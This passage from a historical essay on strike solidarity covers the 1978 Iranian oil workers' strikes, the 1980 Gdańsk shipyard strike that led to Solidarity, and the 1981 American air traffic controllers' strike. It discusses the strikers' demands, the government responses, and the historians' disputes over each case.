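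That night, soldiers drove strikers out of the administrative buildings where they had planned to sleep. The soldiers wounded eleven people. *Le Monde* reported that two of them died, but other accounts do not mention any deaths. By morning the soldiers had arrested about 160 oil workers and 60 other people, mainly students and teachers. At a meeting on 5 November, a member of the strike committee held up a bloodied shirt and argued that the political demands now had to come first. The committee then issued the last list in the table. The raid seems to have changed the majority's minds, since they had chosen caution the day before and there is no sign that they heard any new argument about the Shah overnight.

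### Fuel for homes and fuel for export

By then about 37,000 oil workers were on strike in the south, and Iran's output had fallen from more than six million barrels a day to little more than one million. Members of the consortium of Western companies that produced most of the oil estimated that only 400,000 barrels a day were left for export. At Kharg Island, the main export terminal, four of the fourteen loading berths were open and about thirty tankers were waiting.

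The strikers tried to limit the harm to other Iranians. On 30 October, the Ahwaz association's 60 elected representatives met representatives of the blue-collar workers and announced that production and exports had stopped completely. This was an exaggeration, partly because they also decided at the meeting to keep producing 350,000 barrels a day for domestic use. They kept one of the Ahwaz production units running to supply the refineries at Tehran and Isfahan, and another partly running to supply Abadan. Gas workers cut off exports to the Soviet Union but kept supplying Tehran. The oil company's water and electricity workers declared their support for the strike but stayed at work, and when the company hospital's medical staff struck, four doctors remained for emergencies.

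Jafari says the meeting kept domestic oil flowing to maintain popular support. Some strikers had more personal reasons. One told a reporter that he would kill any colleague who kept heating oil from his elderly mother in Isfahan. The policy gave up little leverage, because the 350,000 barrels came to about 6 per cent of normal output. The strikers could in principle have supplied the whole country and still cut off nearly all of the Shah's oil revenue.

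In practice, the strikers could not fully separate hurting the government from hurting the public. Households needed crude oil to be refined and delivered, and the Abadan refinery's output had dropped from more than 600,000 barrels a day to 340,000. Motorists ran short of petrol even in Abadan. The government also paid many Iranians' salaries from oil revenue, so a strike that spared heating fuel could still hurt them later.

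### Who decided

The committee that made this decision had a reasonable mandate from the Ahwaz staff. Each office elected one representative for every 50 employees, up to three or four for the largest departments, and five or six candidates usually stood for each post. But employees voted in public, by signing next to their preferred candidate's name on a wall where the organisers had put up the names, so it would have taken some courage to sign for an opponent of the strike. The production workers elected their own 20 to 30 representatives. People outside the industry had no vote on how much fuel the country should get.

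A few organisers used a strategic position to impose a strike on workers who had refused to join it. A white-collar supervisor went to Cheshmeh Khosh, north of Ahwaz, to persuade the blue-collar workers to stop production. They refused, and one of the foremen pointed out that white-collar workers had not supported the earlier strikes. The supervisor knew that Cheshmeh Khosh and two other production units sent their oil to Ahwaz through a single pipeline, so he and some colleagues closed the valve.

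Others used threats. One young Islamist at Abadan later said that he and his friends had planned to throw a petrol bomb at the wheels of a bus taking men to the refinery, but the man holding it lost his nerve and threw it into the gutter. They then decided that fire was too dangerous and threw stones at a bus instead. An oil worker at Gachsaran, one of the main oilfields, recalled an agreement to warn strike-breakers twice, then bomb their houses, and finally kill any who persisted if their work was crucial to production. Jafari does not report that anyone carried this out, but a worker who heard about it would have had good reason to stay at home.

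The strikers could answer complaints about their methods by pointing to the dictatorship they lived under. It used informers to identify organisers, and in Ahwaz soldiers usually broke up strikers' meetings after half an hour, so a secret ballot would have been difficult to hold. These conditions explain the poor procedure, but they don't show how many of the 37,000 wanted the political strike.

### Collapse and return

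Soldiers occupied the main oilfields and refineries on 31 October. On 5 November, after rioting in Tehran, the Shah appointed a military government under General Gholam Reza Azhari, which used the soldiers more aggressively. It arrested around 200 strike leaders over the following weeks. Soldiers fetched some workers from their homes and marched others to work at bayonet point. The oil company had already evicted some white-collar strikers from company houses and stopped some of their salaries.

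Until then, many of the strikers had lost little by striking. Iranian law allowed an employer to dismiss a worker after six days' unexplained absence, so strikers turned up on the fifth day and then left again. Many others came to every shift but did hardly any work. They went on drawing their wages and living in company houses, and some drove to their protests in company cars. But the company could withdraw all this at any time.

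The government had much less success replacing the strikers. It brought in retired workers and navy technicians, who damaged turbines and other machinery, at an estimated cost of $3 million in the Aghajari oilfield alone. Some of them did not know which way the oil should flow through the pipes. The government therefore needed the strikers back, and it used both money and force to get them. About 80 per cent of the southern workers had returned by 19 November, after the government raised their pay by 22 per cent and accepted most of their economic demands. By 24 November, output was almost back to normal.

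Jafari's claim that by this time no economic concession could have satisfied the oil workers is too strong for the workforce as a whole, since most of them had just gone back to work after a large one. It is hard to say how much the money contributed to their return, because the soldiers arrived at the same time, but the 12.5 per cent rise in October had failed without them. The strikers also had no national organisation and only weak links with strikers in other industries. Jafari's claim fits the organisers and the younger staff better. On 12 November, the American embassy reported that nearly all the senior and supervisory staff in the oilfields were working, while nearly all those with less than five years' experience were still on strike. This less experienced group made up about 60 per cent of the staff.

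The government had also failed to break the movement in Tehran. On 6 November, the refinery's blue-collar workers marched to the canteen where the white-collar staff had gathered. A few of the staff, who knew about the plan, stood and greeted them with flowers, and the rest joined the strike. The strike now included the people who ran the control rooms. The two groups elected a joint committee of twelve, one for each department, and kept up their protests for most of the month. On 26 November, soldiers entered the oil company's headquarters and injured about 20 office workers, whose colleagues then struck as well.

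The southern strikes resumed in December, and this time the strikers were openly trying to get rid of the Shah. By the end of the month, exports had stopped altogether. Fuel had also run short at home, and *Reasons to Revolt* (Jafari, 2014) cites a report on the shortage from the prime minister's office, dated 16 December. The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, and his last government fell on 11 February.

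### Explaining the change

The French philosopher Michel Foucault, who visited Abadan in November 1978, found it remarkable that well-paid people were striking for political prisoners. He compared the refinery workers with Iran Air pilots, who could hardly complain about their salaries, and thought that a "political spirituality" was driving the whole country. This describes the oil workers poorly, because they had asked for better overtime meals and an end to martial law in the same document. They did earn more on average than most Iranian workers, but unskilled men got the minimum wage, and contract workers had neither job security nor the usual benefits.

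The dates don't support the Islamic Republic's official histories, which give Khomeini the credit. He first mentioned the strikes on 13 October, in passing, after the oil workers had been striking for a month, and gave them serious attention only after the Shah complained about them in a broadcast in early November. Khomeini also had few followers in the refineries at first. An Islamist who started work at Abadan in 1977 recalled that only a few of the 150 people recruited at the time fasted during Ramadan.

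Accounts that emphasise communist agitators have more evidence behind them. Left-wing workers were the strongest group on the early strike committees, and some had spent years preparing. After leaving prison in early 1977, Heshmat Re'isi got a job at a training centre in the oilfields, where every three months he taught about 30 young workers from different wells. They stayed in touch with him after they went back. But the left-wing organisations outside the industry had concentrated on guerrilla warfare and took little interest in strikes until the strikes had started. Agitators also depend on what other workers are willing to support. The same activists were at work in Abadan in early October, when their colleagues wanted a food allowance, and in November, when their colleagues wanted SAVAK abolished.

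Grievances at work explain the early strikes well, but not why people who had just won a pay rise would go on striking for teachers or political prisoners. The average urban household headed by a production or transport worker spent 19 per cent of its budget on housing in 1971 and nearly 30 per cent in 1976. In the oilfields, according to Re'isi, South Korean lorry drivers and white-collar staff ate steak while Iranian labourers got soup.

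Nationalism is part of the explanation. Older workers told younger ones about British discrimination in the oilfields and about the 1953 coup that removed Mohammad Mosaddeq, the prime minister who had nationalised Iranian oil. Foreign managers, whose numbers grew after 1971, were a daily reminder of this history. Nationalism explains the demands about foreign staff and exports to Israel, but it had been present for 25 years without producing a strike like this one.

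Jafari thinks the demands changed because the oil workers came into contact with the wider movement. They went on strike over their own grievances. Then they met students and teachers at demonstrations, saw what soldiers did to other people, and began to see their own troubles as part of something larger. One of them told him, "Suddenly I wasn't anymore just an employee." He had begun to think about his father's hardships and a brother who could not find a job. Jafari also stresses that oil workers knew how much they could disrupt, which gave them reason to think a political strike might work.

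This explanation fits the sequence of events best, especially the abrupt change in Abadan between 4 and 5 November, but it has two weaknesses. Jafari conducted many of his interviews about 35 years later, when people who had helped make a revolution may have remembered their conversion as more complete than it was. Contact alone was also evidently not enough, since oil workers had joined demonstrations in Abadan since August and still put pay first until mid-October. The most important contact may have been with the army, because the Shah gave workers who wanted a pay rise the same enemy as everyone else when he sent soldiers into the refinery.

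### The struggle for control

As the strikes went on, the strikers needed money. The government had closed the Tehran refinery union's bank account in September, and a collection by students did not raise enough. The strike committee turned to Ayatollah Mahmoud Taleqani, a cleric with left-wing sympathies whom some of its members had met in prison. He put them in touch with the merchants of the Tehran bazaar, who gave generously. Mehdi Araqi, an experienced supporter of Khomeini, then joined the strike committee. The clergy also raised money for strikers in Ahwaz and Gachsaran. Left-wing groups agreed in principle that the oil workers needed a strike fund, but one admitted at the time that nobody had taken any real steps to create one.

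Khomeini had meanwhile seen that the strikes could help him. On 9 November, he told clerics to form committees to help people suffering because of the strikes, and he soon declared that every hour of the oil workers' strike was a service to God. Besides using religious language, he and his supporters appealed to the oil workers with talk of social justice, freedom and an end to the plunder of the nation's oil, much as the left did.

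At the end of December, Khomeini sent a delegation to the oilfields under Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran opposition politician, to arrange production for domestic use. The strikers' representatives had already decided to allow this two months earlier. Many of them resented the intervention, but the country was cold and short of fuel, and an agreement with Khomeini's delegates was likely to be popular. In January, his supporters formed a wider committee to decide which strikes in other industries should continue. By the time the Shah left, Khomeini could tell the strikers when to end their strike as well as when to continue it. He ordered them back to work soon after the monarchy fell, and Bazargan became prime minister.

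The oil workers kept their power at first. They elected councils, which claimed a say in how the industry was run. Stork (1980) reports in *Iran's Oil Workers* that an adviser to Hassan Nazih, the new head of the state oil company, complained in 1979 that managers were spending an "enormous amount" of time in talks with the workers' committees. That September, the government dismissed Nazih and accused him of treason, allegedly because he had failed to purge the company of people it considered un-Islamic. Abadan's workers gave the new oil minister a nearly riotous reception on his first visit.

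The workers were no longer united, however. Stork describes a workforce divided between Islamists, the radical left and reformists, and the governor of Khuzestan blamed a fall in exports on friction between left-wing and right-wing workers at Kharg Island. Talks on a new three-year wage contract were due to begin in March 1980, but no result had been reported by late April. The Iranian press did not discuss the oil workers' demands. By late 1981, according to Jafari, the forces around Khomeini had monopolised state power and repressed their rivals, and by 1982 the government had suppressed the councils too.

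### What the strikers asked for and what they got

None of the lists of demands from October and November called for an Islamic republic, or even for the Shah to go. By December the strikers wanted him out, as did the millions of people who marched against him that month. But wanting to remove the Shah did not necessarily mean supporting whoever replaced him. In a referendum in March 1979, Iranians voted for an Islamic republic by an official majority of 98 per cent. The ballot offered only yes or no to an Islamic republic, and no constitution had yet been published.

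Judged by the Ahwaz list of demands, the revolution looked like a success for a few months. The Shah's political prisoners were free, SAVAK was gone, and the foreign managers had left. The new government also stopped selling oil to Israel and South Africa, but it later filled the prisons again. The strikers had asked for an end to discrimination against women in the oil industry, but within a few years the law required women throughout Iran to cover their hair. Even the demand about foreigners was in doubt by the spring of 1980, when Stork reported that managers planned to negotiate with foreign technicians.

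The workers who made the broad demands appear to have been sincere, and they took serious risks. They also had more leverage than almost any other group of workers in the world, but only through their power to stop the oil, which they could use to deprive the Shah of revenue. Once he had gone, another strike would have hurt a government that most of the country still supported, and the strikers no longer agreed on whether to oppose it. The last demand on the Abadan list of 28 October had been to replace the existing unions with genuine ones, which might have let the workers settle that question for themselves.

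## How a settled strike in Gdańsk became a strike for other workers, 1980

In August 1980, workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk won most of their main demands after two days on strike, and their leader announced that the strike was over. By that evening, perhaps a thousand of them had begun another strike on behalf of workers elsewhere. That second strike led to Solidarity, the first trade union in the Soviet bloc independent of the government.

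### One plant at a time

In 1980, Poland's communist party ran the government, which owned nearly all of the country's industry. The government raised meat prices on 1 July, and strikes broke out in many towns. Machcewicz describes in *„Pokój Brzeski” 1980. Władze wobec sierpniowego strajku w Trójmieście* how officials bargained with each workplace separately. They offered pay rises and small local improvements, such as washroom repairs, but refused to discuss general complaints about empty shops or the privileges of the police. In mid-July, the railways and buses stopped in the eastern city of Lublin. A deputy prime minister went there, settled with one plant after another and had the city working again within days. Like the rulers in the simple model, Poland's leaders found it cheaper to pay off strikers group by group.

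On 7 August, the Gdańsk shipyard's managers sacked Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator five months from retirement who belonged to a small illegal union, the Free Trade Unions of the Coast. In response, Bogdan Borusewicz, another member, planned a strike with three young shipyard workers, and it started on the morning of 14 August. Lech Wałęsa, an electrician whom the yard had dismissed in 1976, climbed over a gate and took charge. The organisers had meant to ask for Walentynowicz's reinstatement, a cost-of-living allowance and a pay rise of 1,000 złoty a month. According to Kozłowski, in *Najdłuższy dzień* ("The Longest Day"), workers then brought their own demands on slips of paper, and the organisers had to add them to keep the workers' support.

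The yard's 16,000 workers could not do the kind of damage Iran's oil workers had done, because Poland could wait for its ships. Their leverage came mostly from their numbers and from the events of ten years before. KARTA's *The Days of Solidarity*, a collection of testimony and documents, reports that in December 1970 soldiers fired on strikers leaving the yard through Gate No. 2. Soldiers and police killed more than 40 people along the coast that month, and the Party's leader lost his post. On the first day of the 1980 strike, a deputy prime minister warned the leadership that crowds might take to the streets again and that the government would have to respond with force.

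### The settlement

The yard's director, Klemens Gniech, handled the talks skilfully. He had delegates from every department added to the strike committee, which grew to more than 100 people. The regional Party leader, Tadeusz Fiszbach, had meanwhile ordered Party activists to get onto strike committees. Gniech concentrated on pay. *Spring in Summer* (Harris, 2015), a thesis on the Polish strikes, describes how the delegates called out their departments' answers one at a time over the loudspeakers on 16 August. Some would take the 1,200 złoty raise Gniech offered and others wanted 2,000, but most would settle for 1,500, about a quarter of the average wage.

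Gniech agreed to 1,500, took back Walentynowicz and Wałęsa, and promised a memorial to the dead of 1970. Fiszbach guaranteed the strikers' safety in writing. The committee voted to end the strike, but to resume it if the authorities ignored the demands of other workplaces. Wałęsa announced the decision at 2.17 that afternoon (Kazański 2020, *Sierpień ’80 w Gdańsku*). One worker later recalled hugging his colleagues in tears.

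Few of the delegates had worried much about workers elsewhere. When a man from a shipyard in nearby Gdynia told them that nobody was negotiating with the workers there, they shouted that it was not their business. A journalist heard others say that their departments had not sent them to fight for "some dairy or bakery".

The other strikers had good reason to be frightened. The Party estimated that about 85,000 people in the area were not at work. Many had walked out to support the shipyard, and most had no agreement of their own and no promise that they would keep their jobs. The transport workers also had a grievance, because Borusewicz had gone to a bus depot in Gdynia the night before and agreed that neither they nor the shipyard workers would return to work without the other group. Henryka Krzywonos, a tram driver, burst into the hall and shouted that they would be lost without the yard,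 because "Buses can't face tanks!"

### At the gates

Wałęsa changed his mind and declared a solidarity strike, but the managers controlled the loudspeakers and were broadcasting the settlement. Thousands of people were already leaving for the weekend. Walentynowicz ran to the gates to stop them, along with Alina Pienkowska, a nurse at the yard's clinic, and Ewa Ossowska, a young opposition activist.

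At one gate, Walentynowicz pleaded for the small workplaces. A man said he had a family and had not been home for three days, and asked her in the name of what utopia she wanted another strike. She burst into tears. Pienkowska climbed onto a barrel and spoke, and a young man in the crowd said she was right, because the authorities would never forgive them for those three days. At least one worker, then, seems to have stayed partly for his own protection. The written guarantee came from the same Party that had sent in the army in 1970, and 16,000 people would find it hard to enforce once they had gone home.

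Kozłowski thinks the women succeeded where male guards had failed because the men trying to leave did not want to push past them, and so had to listen. Social pressure also helped. Wałęsa arrived on an electric trolley, had a narrow side gate opened and told the workers that anyone who wished could leave, but that he would be the last to go. Few wanted to walk out in front of their colleagues, though many climbed over the fence elsewhere.

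Most of the workforce still went home. Guards that night mentioned 100 or 200 people staying, while Walentynowicz put the number at 6,000. Kozłowski estimates no more than a thousand, or about 6 per cent of the workforce. A *Financial Times* correspondent at one of the gates noticed that the people leaving were mainly older, and called the continuing strike "a strike by 20-year olds".

### What historians dispute

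The European Solidarity Centre, a museum in Gdańsk, repeats the popular story that women saved the strike. Kozłowski accepts that they mattered most at the gates but points out that Wałęsa, the three young organisers and others were there too. He gives equal credit to the delegates from other workplaces, who had rushed in shouting that the shipyard had betrayed them. Kazański disputes another well-known story, that Krzywonos began the transport strike by stopping her tram. She could not have, because drivers at one bus depot had been refusing to leave it since about 4:30 that morning.

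The argument about Wałęsa is more bitter, and three accounts of his role do not fit the evidence well. Sadowska (2012) writes that he signed the settlement behind the strikers' backs. Walentynowicz came to suspect that he had joined the opposition to keep the strike within limits. Wałęsa said later in 1980 that he had ended the first strike deliberately, to get rid of the management's people on the committee. But the committee voted for the settlement, the yard applauded it, and in November 1980 Walentynowicz still described it as something that "we" had voted through. Borusewicz, who was sitting beside Wałęsa and urging him to drag out the talks, thought that he had simply lost control of the meeting. Wałęsa was exhausted and had almost lost his voice.

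### From eight demands to twenty-one

That night, delegates from 21 workplaces met in the shipyard and formed the Inter-Enterprise Strike Committee, with Wałęsa as chairman. They began to merge their lists of demands into one. The table compares the merged list with the shipyard's list of 14 August, as the local Party reported it to Warsaw.

| Kind of demand | Shipyard, 14 August | Joint committee |
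|---|---|---|
| Sectional | 4: Walentynowicz's job, a cost-of-living allowance, a rise of 1,000 złoty, immunity for the strike committee | 3: strike pay, a rise of 2,000 złoty, higher travel allowances |
| General economic | 2: higher pensions, better supplies in the shops | 11: pay linked to prices, more food for the home market, an end to special high-priced and hard-currency sales, meat rationing, earlier retirement, more equal pensions, better health care, more nursery places, three years' paid maternity leave, shorter waits for housing, free Saturdays |
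| Political | 2: a monument to the dead of 1970, release of political prisoners | 7: independent unions, the right to strike, free speech, redress for people punished for their views, publicity for the committee, open debate on economic reform, managers chosen on merit and an end to official privileges |

The share of sectional demands fell from half to a seventh. That is roughly what one would expect when workers from a tram depot, a refinery and several shipyards have to agree on a single list, because they all care about food and pensions but not about each other's bonuses. A few demands could go in another row. For example, the committee asked for 2,000 złoty for "every employee", which might have meant everyone in Poland. The change also did not happen all at once, since the shipyard's strikers had added independent unions to their own list by 15 August.

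Borusewicz put the demands in order of importance and moved independent unions to the top. Two early drafts had included them only indirectly, by citing an international labour convention in fourth or fifth place. He had listened to recordings of the talks that ended the 1971 strike in Szczecin, another port, where the negotiators had started with the easiest points and walked into a trap. This time, he said, the rule would be all or nothing. He also crossed out a demand for free elections, which he regarded as asking the Party to hand over power.

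### How the joint committee worked

The delegates agreed that only the joint committee could negotiate for the strikers. Together with the all-or-nothing rule, this meant that the strongest group could no longer settle alone. In the invented country where oil workers strike alongside teachers and textile workers, the government did best by buying off only the oil workers. If the oil workers have handed their bargaining to a joint committee, the government can't do that, and paying everyone 1,500 is cheaper than refusing everyone and losing 3,150.

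But the rule can also leave strikers worse off. If the joint list cost 4,000, the government would do better to refuse everything, and the oil workers would lose the 1,000 they could have won by themselves. A joint committee therefore has to keep its list small enough that the government would rather accept it than refuse, which helps to explain why Borusewicz crossed out the demand for free elections.

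The committee was partly democratic. Each workplace sent two delegates to a full meeting, held twice a day. The leadership, called the presidium, had seats for the main shipyards, ports, refinery and transport company, but Borusewicz admitted that he and Wałęsa had filled it with people they trusted. After what the enlarged shipyard committee had done, Borusewicz did not want to depend on strangers again. People without a workplace, such as pensioners, had no delegates, although the strikers asked for higher pensions. The committee arranged for hospitals, waterworks, gasworks, food producers and the suburban railway to keep running.

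The strike for other workers first had to win over the shipyard's own workforce. Thousands of workers who had left on Saturday came back on Monday morning, and Gniech appealed to them over the loudspeakers to honour the settlement. Strikers jeered at the returning workers, hit them with rolled-up newspapers and spat at some of them until Borusewicz stopped them and opened the gates. He knew that the returning workers might simply start work. In one workshop, a few men did. The foreman told a colleague that somebody had to go first, and the man replied that he would work if the majority did, but would not be the first. Almost everyone joined the strike.

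### The government tries again

On 19 August, the deputy prime minister Tadeusz Pyka persuaded the strike committees of 17 workplaces to negotiate without the joint committee. Among them were the port of Gdańsk and two shipyards next to the Lenin yard, whose workers had called Walentynowicz and her colleagues traitors and strike-breakers the previous Saturday. At one of these, the Repair Shipyard, supporters of the talks removed their 19-year-old strike leader for opposing them and briefly locked him up. By one journalist's account, Pyka offered 60 tons of meat, and when the minister beside him said there was no meat, Pyka told him to shut up. He also offered two factories to make housing components.

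The 17 committees agreed to go back to work, but the deal collapsed within a day or so. Some workforces rebelled, and port workers complained that Pyka had promised nothing about the monument. The port and the Repair Shipyard formed new strike committees. The Party's leadership was also appalled, because the country could not afford Pyka's promises. His failure therefore does not clearly show that the workers preferred solidarity to money, since the money may never have existed. The transport workers are a better example. On the evening of 16 August, three days before Pyka's talks, their negotiators accepted a 50 per cent rise on condition that the buses and trams ran again the next day. The crews rejected the deal and stayed on strike.

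The joint committee also opposed separate deals for a practical reason. It warned that without independent unions, the government could later cancel every other concession. Pyka's successor, Mieczysław Jagielski, spent a day or two trying to negotiate with individual plants before recognising the committee on 22 August. It represented 388 workplaces when the talks began the next day, and about 800 by the end of the month. Stanisław Kania, who was managing the crisis for the Party, later admitted that "we thought it was about a pay rise."

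### Why it held together

The killings of 1970 gave people in different workplaces a shared grievance and a reason to stay off the streets. When the second strike began, some workers scraped the identity numbers off their helmets, because the police had used those numbers to find strikers ten years earlier. Occupying the yard was safer than marching. On 16 August, the interior minister directed the police to watch peaceful protests without intervening, but to act if public order broke down. The occupation also kept replacement workers out and gave delegates from elsewhere a place to meet.

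Borusewicz later conceded that the government could still have ended the strike by force that night, since the strikers did not have enough guards for the walls. Harris argues that the authorities held back partly because they feared another 1970 and partly because they were negotiating loans from Western banks that Poland needed to pay its debts.

Activists supplied the plan and many of the contacts. Intellectuals had founded KOR, the Workers' Defence Committee, in 1976 to help workers whom the government had punished for striking, and its members worked closely with the Free Trade Unions of the Coast. Both groups had people in several workplaces and wanted a wave of strikes that would change the political system. When the authorities cut the region's telephone lines, couriers took news to Jacek Kuroń, a KOR leader in Warsaw, and Radio Free Europe broadcast it across Poland. Kozłowski doubts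 that most shipyard workers saw the need for a solidarity strike until activists and other strikers demanded one. Walentynowicz and Wałęsa were both activists and workers, so the strike may only partly fit Lenin's view that political aims must come to workers from outside.

Gniech had used loudspeakers to divide the strikers on 16 August, but loudspeakers later let the strikers monitor their own leaders. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Polish strikers win union rights from Communist Party*, they carried the final talks with Jagielski to delegates and journalists outside the room. Those listeners would have heard if a negotiator had abandoned the bakery workers.

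### The agreement and its limit

Jagielski and the committee signed the agreement on 31 August. The government accepted independent unions and the right to strike, and made promises on the other 19 points, some firmer than others. It agreed to review censorship, for instance, but not to abolish it. At the last moment, the strikers had refused to sign unless the government freed Kuroń and other arrested dissidents, and Jagielski had publicly promised to release them the next day.

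In return, the committee accepted the Party's "leading role" in the state, public ownership of industry and Poland's alliance with the Soviet Union. Mazur explains in *The Gdańsk Agreement as a political experiment* that Poland's constitution gave the Party a leading role in building socialism, which could cover almost anything. Tadeusz Kowalik, one of the committee's advisers, and his colleagues hoped the agreement's wording would confine that role to the state, so that the Party would have no authority over unions. Some strike leaders feared that the clause would give the Party an excuse to interfere, but the others outvoted them.

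They were right to worry, although different wording probably would not have helped. The strikers had taken on a government that could call on Soviet troops, and they believed it might. The clause probably did more to make the agreement possible than to weaken it.

### Ten million members

In September, delegates from across the country met in Gdańsk and chose to form one national union, Solidarity, instead of a federation of separate ones. This applied the reasoning behind the joint committee to the whole country, since a national union could stop a strong region or industry from settling by itself. By late 1981, about ten million of the twelve million wage earners belonged to Solidarity. That made it an encompassing organisation in Olson's sense, because its members would bear most of any harm it did to the economy.

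The Party never accepted the arrangement. On 13 December 1981, the government imposed martial law, sent tanks into the streets and interned thousands of activists. Police shot dead nine miners during a strike at the Wujek colliery, and the government banned the union the following year. The union had limited itself partly because it feared a Soviet invasion, but KARTA quotes a Soviet leader who told his colleagues three days before martial law that they would not send troops even if Solidarity took power.

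Solidarity survived underground. After new strikes in 1988, the government agreed to talks, which ended in April 1989 with an agreement to legalize the union again and hold partly free elections. Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest that June, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki, who had led the strikers' advisers in Gdańsk, became prime minister. The strikes of 1980 were not the only cause, since the Soviet Union had also changed by then, but the talks are hard to imagine without a movement of that size behind Solidarity's negotiators.

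### Did the workers win?

In *The Defeat of Solidarity* (2005), the American political scientist David Ost argued that industrial workers were hurt by reforms their own union supported. In January 1990, Mazowiecki's government freed most prices, cut subsidies to industry and heavily taxed firms that raised wages too fast. Union leaders agreed to shield the government from strikes. Average real wages fell by about a quarter that year, by official figures, and unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 16 per cent by the end of 1993. The Gdańsk shipyard went bankrupt in 1996. Ost thought that Solidarity's leaders had come to see workers as an obstacle to a market economy, and that workers with no one to represent their economic anger turned to the nationalist right.

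The American economist Jeffrey Sachs, who advised on the reforms, had already argued in *Poland's Jump to the Market Economy* (1993) that the wage figures exaggerated the fall in living standards, because in 1989 people often could not find anything to buy with their money. The economy also recovered sooner than any other in the former Soviet bloc, and by 1996 it had regained its 1989 output. These are strong arguments that the reforms served the public interest, but Ost's complaint was about who bore the losses, and a country can grow richer while its welders lose their jobs.

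The reformers also had little mandate from 1980. None of the 21 demands called for a market economy, and several conflicted with one, including meat rationing and wages that rose automatically with prices. But the first two, for independent unions and the right to strike, gave workers a way to object to the new government's policies. In May 1993, Solidarity's members of parliament proposed the vote of no confidence that brought down a government led by their former allies, and voters returned the former communists to power that September.

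## Why the American air traffic controllers struck alone in 1981

American air traffic controllers walked out in 1981 without the legal right to strike that the strikers in Gdańsk had won in August 1980. Almost nobody walked out with them. They worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that runs air traffic control. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), represented about 85 per cent of the 17,500 controllers. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz report in *More Than a Labor Dispute* that airlines then carried 800,000 passengers a day on 14,000 flights, all of which needed controllers.

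### The demands and the offers

PATCO's president, Robert Poli, opened negotiations in February 1981 with 96 demands. Magnuson's *Turbulence in the Tower*, a *Time* report from the first week of the strike, identifies three that the union was serious about. The union wanted a rise of $10,000 a year for every controller, plus cost-of-living increases twice a year at one and a half times the rate of inflation. It also wanted to cut the working week from 40 hours to 32, and to let controllers retire on 75 per cent of base pay after 20 years' work, at any age. The existing rules gave them half pay, either at 50 after 20 years' work or at any age after 25 years' work.

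Controllers were already well paid. According to Smollett's *A Blank Check for Reagan*, they earned $33,000 on average, compared with $21,452 for the average federal employee, and their pay ranged from $20,462 at quiet airports to $49,229. EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike* reports that Poli wanted to raise the top salary to $73,420.

Estimates of the cost of PATCO's demands vary, partly because the package shrank during the talks and partly because each side calculated the cost separately. PATCO said it had cut the cost from $1.1 billion to about $500 million by the end of July. The FAA put the reduced package at $681 million, and Butterworth and colleagues give $770 million. The $10,000 raise, which got most of the attention, would have cost only $175 million for 17,500 people. Much of the rest would presumably have gone to pensions and to hiring extra controllers to cover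 the shorter week.

Sources also describe the government's offer differently. In June, the transportation secretary, Drew Lewis, offered a package worth $40 million, or about $2,300 per controller. Pels (1995), in *The Pressures of PATCO*, describes a rise of $2,500 on top of the $1,400 controllers were due from that year's general federal pay rise. Magnuson gives $4,000, including the general rise, and ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* reports increases of up to 11 per cent. These look like roughly the same offer, counted in different ways. Butterworth and colleagues say it included a shorter week, but according to Magnuson the week stayed at 40 hours and controllers would have received time and a half after 36.

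Poli accepted the offer because he could not yet call a strike. PATCO's rules required the support of 80 per cent of controllers, and he did not have it by his deadline of 22 June. The union's executive board then recommended that members reject the deal, and they rejected it by 13,495 votes to 616, according to Nagel's *PATCO Strike*. Voting against an offer is much less risky than walking out, so the result exaggerated how ready members were to strike.

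### Why they expected to win

Joseph McCartin's *Collision Course*, the fullest history of the controllers' union, PATCO, traces the strike back to 1962, when President Kennedy allowed federal employees to join unions and bargain collectively (reviewed in Labor Notes' *Pulling Clues From the Wreckage of PATCO*, 2012). According to *Winging It*, The Nation's review of the book, Kennedy's administration wanted to keep wages and hours out of the bargaining. This left the union with little to negotiate, so controllers looked for other ways to put pressure on the FAA.

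In 1968 the controllers delayed flights by following the FAA's rules to the letter. Only a minority took part, but they worked in the right places and disrupted schedules across the country. Their sickouts in 1969 and 1970 were less successful, and after the second the FAA fired about 100 local leaders. In 1971 the marine engineers' union and other port unions helped the fired controllers by threatening to hold up a wheat shipment to the Soviet Union, and President Nixon agreed to rehire them as part of a deal to move the wheat. Labor Notes points out that many controllers learned the wrong lesson from this, because they saw that the fired men had beaten the government and forgot who had helped them.

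Slowdowns were a poor guide to how a strike would go for another reason. A controller who works slowly keeps others off the radar screen, while one who strikes leaves it free for a supervisor. Iran's oil workers had an advantage similar to that of controllers in a slowdown, because they came to every shift and did hardly any work.

The law must have seemed a weak threat too. Poli liked to say that the only illegal strike was an unsuccessful one. The Global Nonviolent Action Database counts about 22 unauthorised strikes by government unions in the years before 1981 and says that none brought penalties. That is an exaggeration, because controllers were dismissed in 1970, but they got their jobs back.

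The controllers also thought Ronald Reagan was on their side. PATCO was one of the few unions to endorse him in 1980. According to Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers’ Strike*, it did so mainly because it disliked President Carter's head of the FAA. Reagan wrote to Poli that October promising modern equipment, and staffing levels and working days that would keep the public safe. The president of the pilots' union later recalled Poli saying in May 1981 that Reagan had secretly agreed to give in after a short strike. A founder of PATCO who had become an FAA manager told a similar story. Both men were on the other side of the dispute, so their accounts may be unreliable. If Poli did believe this, he was wrong. In his *Diary Entry* for 1 August 1981, Reagan wrote that he would announce that strikers had lost their jobs and would not get them back.

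### The walkout and the replacements

About 13,000 controllers walked out at 7 a.m. on Monday 3 August. Within four hours, Reagan appeared in the White House Rose Garden, read out the oath they had signed not to strike against the government, and gave them 48 hours to return. As Robert (2016) recounts in *On This Day*, Reagan had led a strike himself as president of the film actors' union, and he said he respected the right of private-sector workers to strike. But federal law barred anyone who struck against the government from holding a government job. Between 1,260 and 1,650 controllers went back, depending on the source, and the government fired more than 11,000.

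Judges froze the union's $3.5 million strike fund and imposed fines that soon exceeded $1 million a day. Federal marshals took several local leaders to jail, some of them in chains. In October, the board that oversees federal unions withdrew PATCO's right to represent the controllers, the first time a federal union had lost its right to represent workers.

The FAA had been preparing for a strike since 1980. It put about 3,000 supervisors to work at the radar screens, along with 2,000 controllers who had not struck or had come back, and 900 from the armed forces. These 5,900 people were about a third of the normal workforce. Pels puts the total at 10,000, which would still have left the FAA 7,000 short.

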